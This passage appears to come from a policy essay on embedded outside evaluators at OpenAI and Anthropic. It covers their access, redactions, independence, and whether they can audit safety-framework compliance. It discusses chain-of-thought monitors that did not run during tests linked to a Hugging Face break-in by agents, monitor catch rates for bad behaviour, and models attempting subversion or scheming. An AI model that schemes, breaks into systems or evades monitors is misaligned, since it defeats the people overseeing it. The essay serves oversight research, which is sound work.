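The last claim is only that such reasoning would be detectable. Six weeks earlier, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) had proposed the stronger claim that it "would be detected". Reasoning is detectable if a monitor could recognise it, but detecting it requires somebody to run the monitor. According to GovAI, OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents' reasoning in those tests could have been detectable even though those monitors were not running. Apollo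 will publish on detectability and internal use together, so it could examine this gap.

Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining three claims. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

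The attestation rule for what employees tell Apollo is stricter. For example, an engineer might mention that a model was in use before its safeguards were ready, which Apollo can't prove independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but perhaps not that it concerned the model's early use.

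### The pledge beside the agreements

Altman promised employee-like access, so a fair comparison is with an OpenAI employee who does similar work.

| | Such an employee | The November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Time | As long as the job lasts | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Systems | Whatever the team uses | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on Transluce's further requests |
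| Colleagues | Can ask anyone whose work is relevant | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Internal messages | Ordinary use of Slack, the messaging service | No assessor has access, according to one critic |
| Publication | Only with the company's permission | Public reports, with redactions |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. She asked readers to imagine being an employee without Slack who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Transluce likewise writes that its own access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge, since its announcement cites the White House Accord and omits the pledge.

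Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not pre-approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce intends to follow its pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

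The critics are right about the pledge. The lack of an industry standard is a weak defence, because Altman named one himself when he compared evaluators with employees. But the agreements go well beyond what outsiders usually had before, and evaluators can publish a critical report, which employees can't. Anthropic's published terms for METR are closer to Anthropic's own pledge, especially on talking to staff.

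Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would severely limit an audit of the invented commitment, because the sign-off rule concerns internal use. If the officer never signed off on a model that the company never released, an auditor working under these terms could tell the board committee but not the public.

### Whether presence produces evidence

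Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how outside evaluators' access to companies' operations can yield useful results. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An evaluator could spend four months inside a developer, attend every meeting and leave with impressions that nobody else can check.

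METR's study at Anthropic shows that much uncertainty can remain after eleven weeks of good access. By its main measure, recent progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate. According to Lorica, other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the result to 1.4. The access was still worth having, since outsiders could not have made the internal comparison without it.

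Defining claims in advance, as Apollo does, makes it clearer what would count as evidence, but some claims remain hard to support. A single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but a lack of alarms is much weaker evidence for it because monitors can miss attempts. GovAI cites a METR experiment in which monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average, and 80% when they could read the model's reasoning. Evaluators therefore need to measure the monitors' catch rate before they treat a lack of alarms as evidence that no attempts occurred.

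The sign-off is easier to check. If the records are complete and reliable, an evaluator needs two timestamps and a matching hash, and another auditor with the same files would reach the same answer.

### Closeness and dependence

Evaluators who work with a developer's staff every day may find it harder to report their failures, such as an officer signing late. GovAI accepts that long-term proximity can weaken independence, and suggests that colleagues who are not embedded review the findings periodically. Those colleagues need to see the evidence to check whether it supports the findings, so the confidentiality agreement should cover at least one of them. Rotating the embedded evaluators would also help, but it would remove people who know the systems.

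Financial dependence adds to the problem. Anthropic's own conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it could survive losing this client more easily than a small nonprofit could, but it also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. METR receives no fee for its work at Anthropic, nor does Transluce for its work at OpenAI, but each still relies on the company for computing power and future invitations.

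These are reasons to manage embedded assessments carefully, and they apply almost as strongly to outside evaluators who want early access to the next model. An embedded evaluator at least has more ways to notice that a company is withholding something.

### Safety claims and kept promises

Apollo's four claims concern the model and how well people can monitor it, whereas a compliance audit examines what the company did. All four claims could therefore be true of a developer that broke its framework. For example, the invented company's model might have no tendency towards subversion, and the officer might still have signed a day late.

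The other November agreements cover similar subjects. Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, which is closer to reviewing their adequacy than to checking that staff ran them when promised. GovAI's recommended minimum for embedded assessments also covers risk management, namely the monitoring and control of internal agents, and model alignment. It postpones assessing compliance with any future commitments on the pace of development.

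Anthropic describes a broader role in its announcement with Accenture, saying that embedded evaluators can verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". The closest published result to such a check so far is METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. A compliance auditor would also check what the framework required once the models had crossed it, and whether Anthropic did it.

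Embedded evaluators are well placed to ask such questions, because they already know the systems and the staff. SB 53 requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Evaluators who report quarterly could compare each summary with what they had seen inside the developer.

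The simplest way to cover compliance in an agreement like Apollo's would be to add a fifth claim, that every model above the threshold was safeguard-tested and signed off before anyone used it internally. The access list for Apollo's first stage includes checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training, but not approvals or a log of who loaded which model. OpenAI could add both at little risk, since it has already agreed to show training data, which would help a rival far more than a list of dates and hashes.
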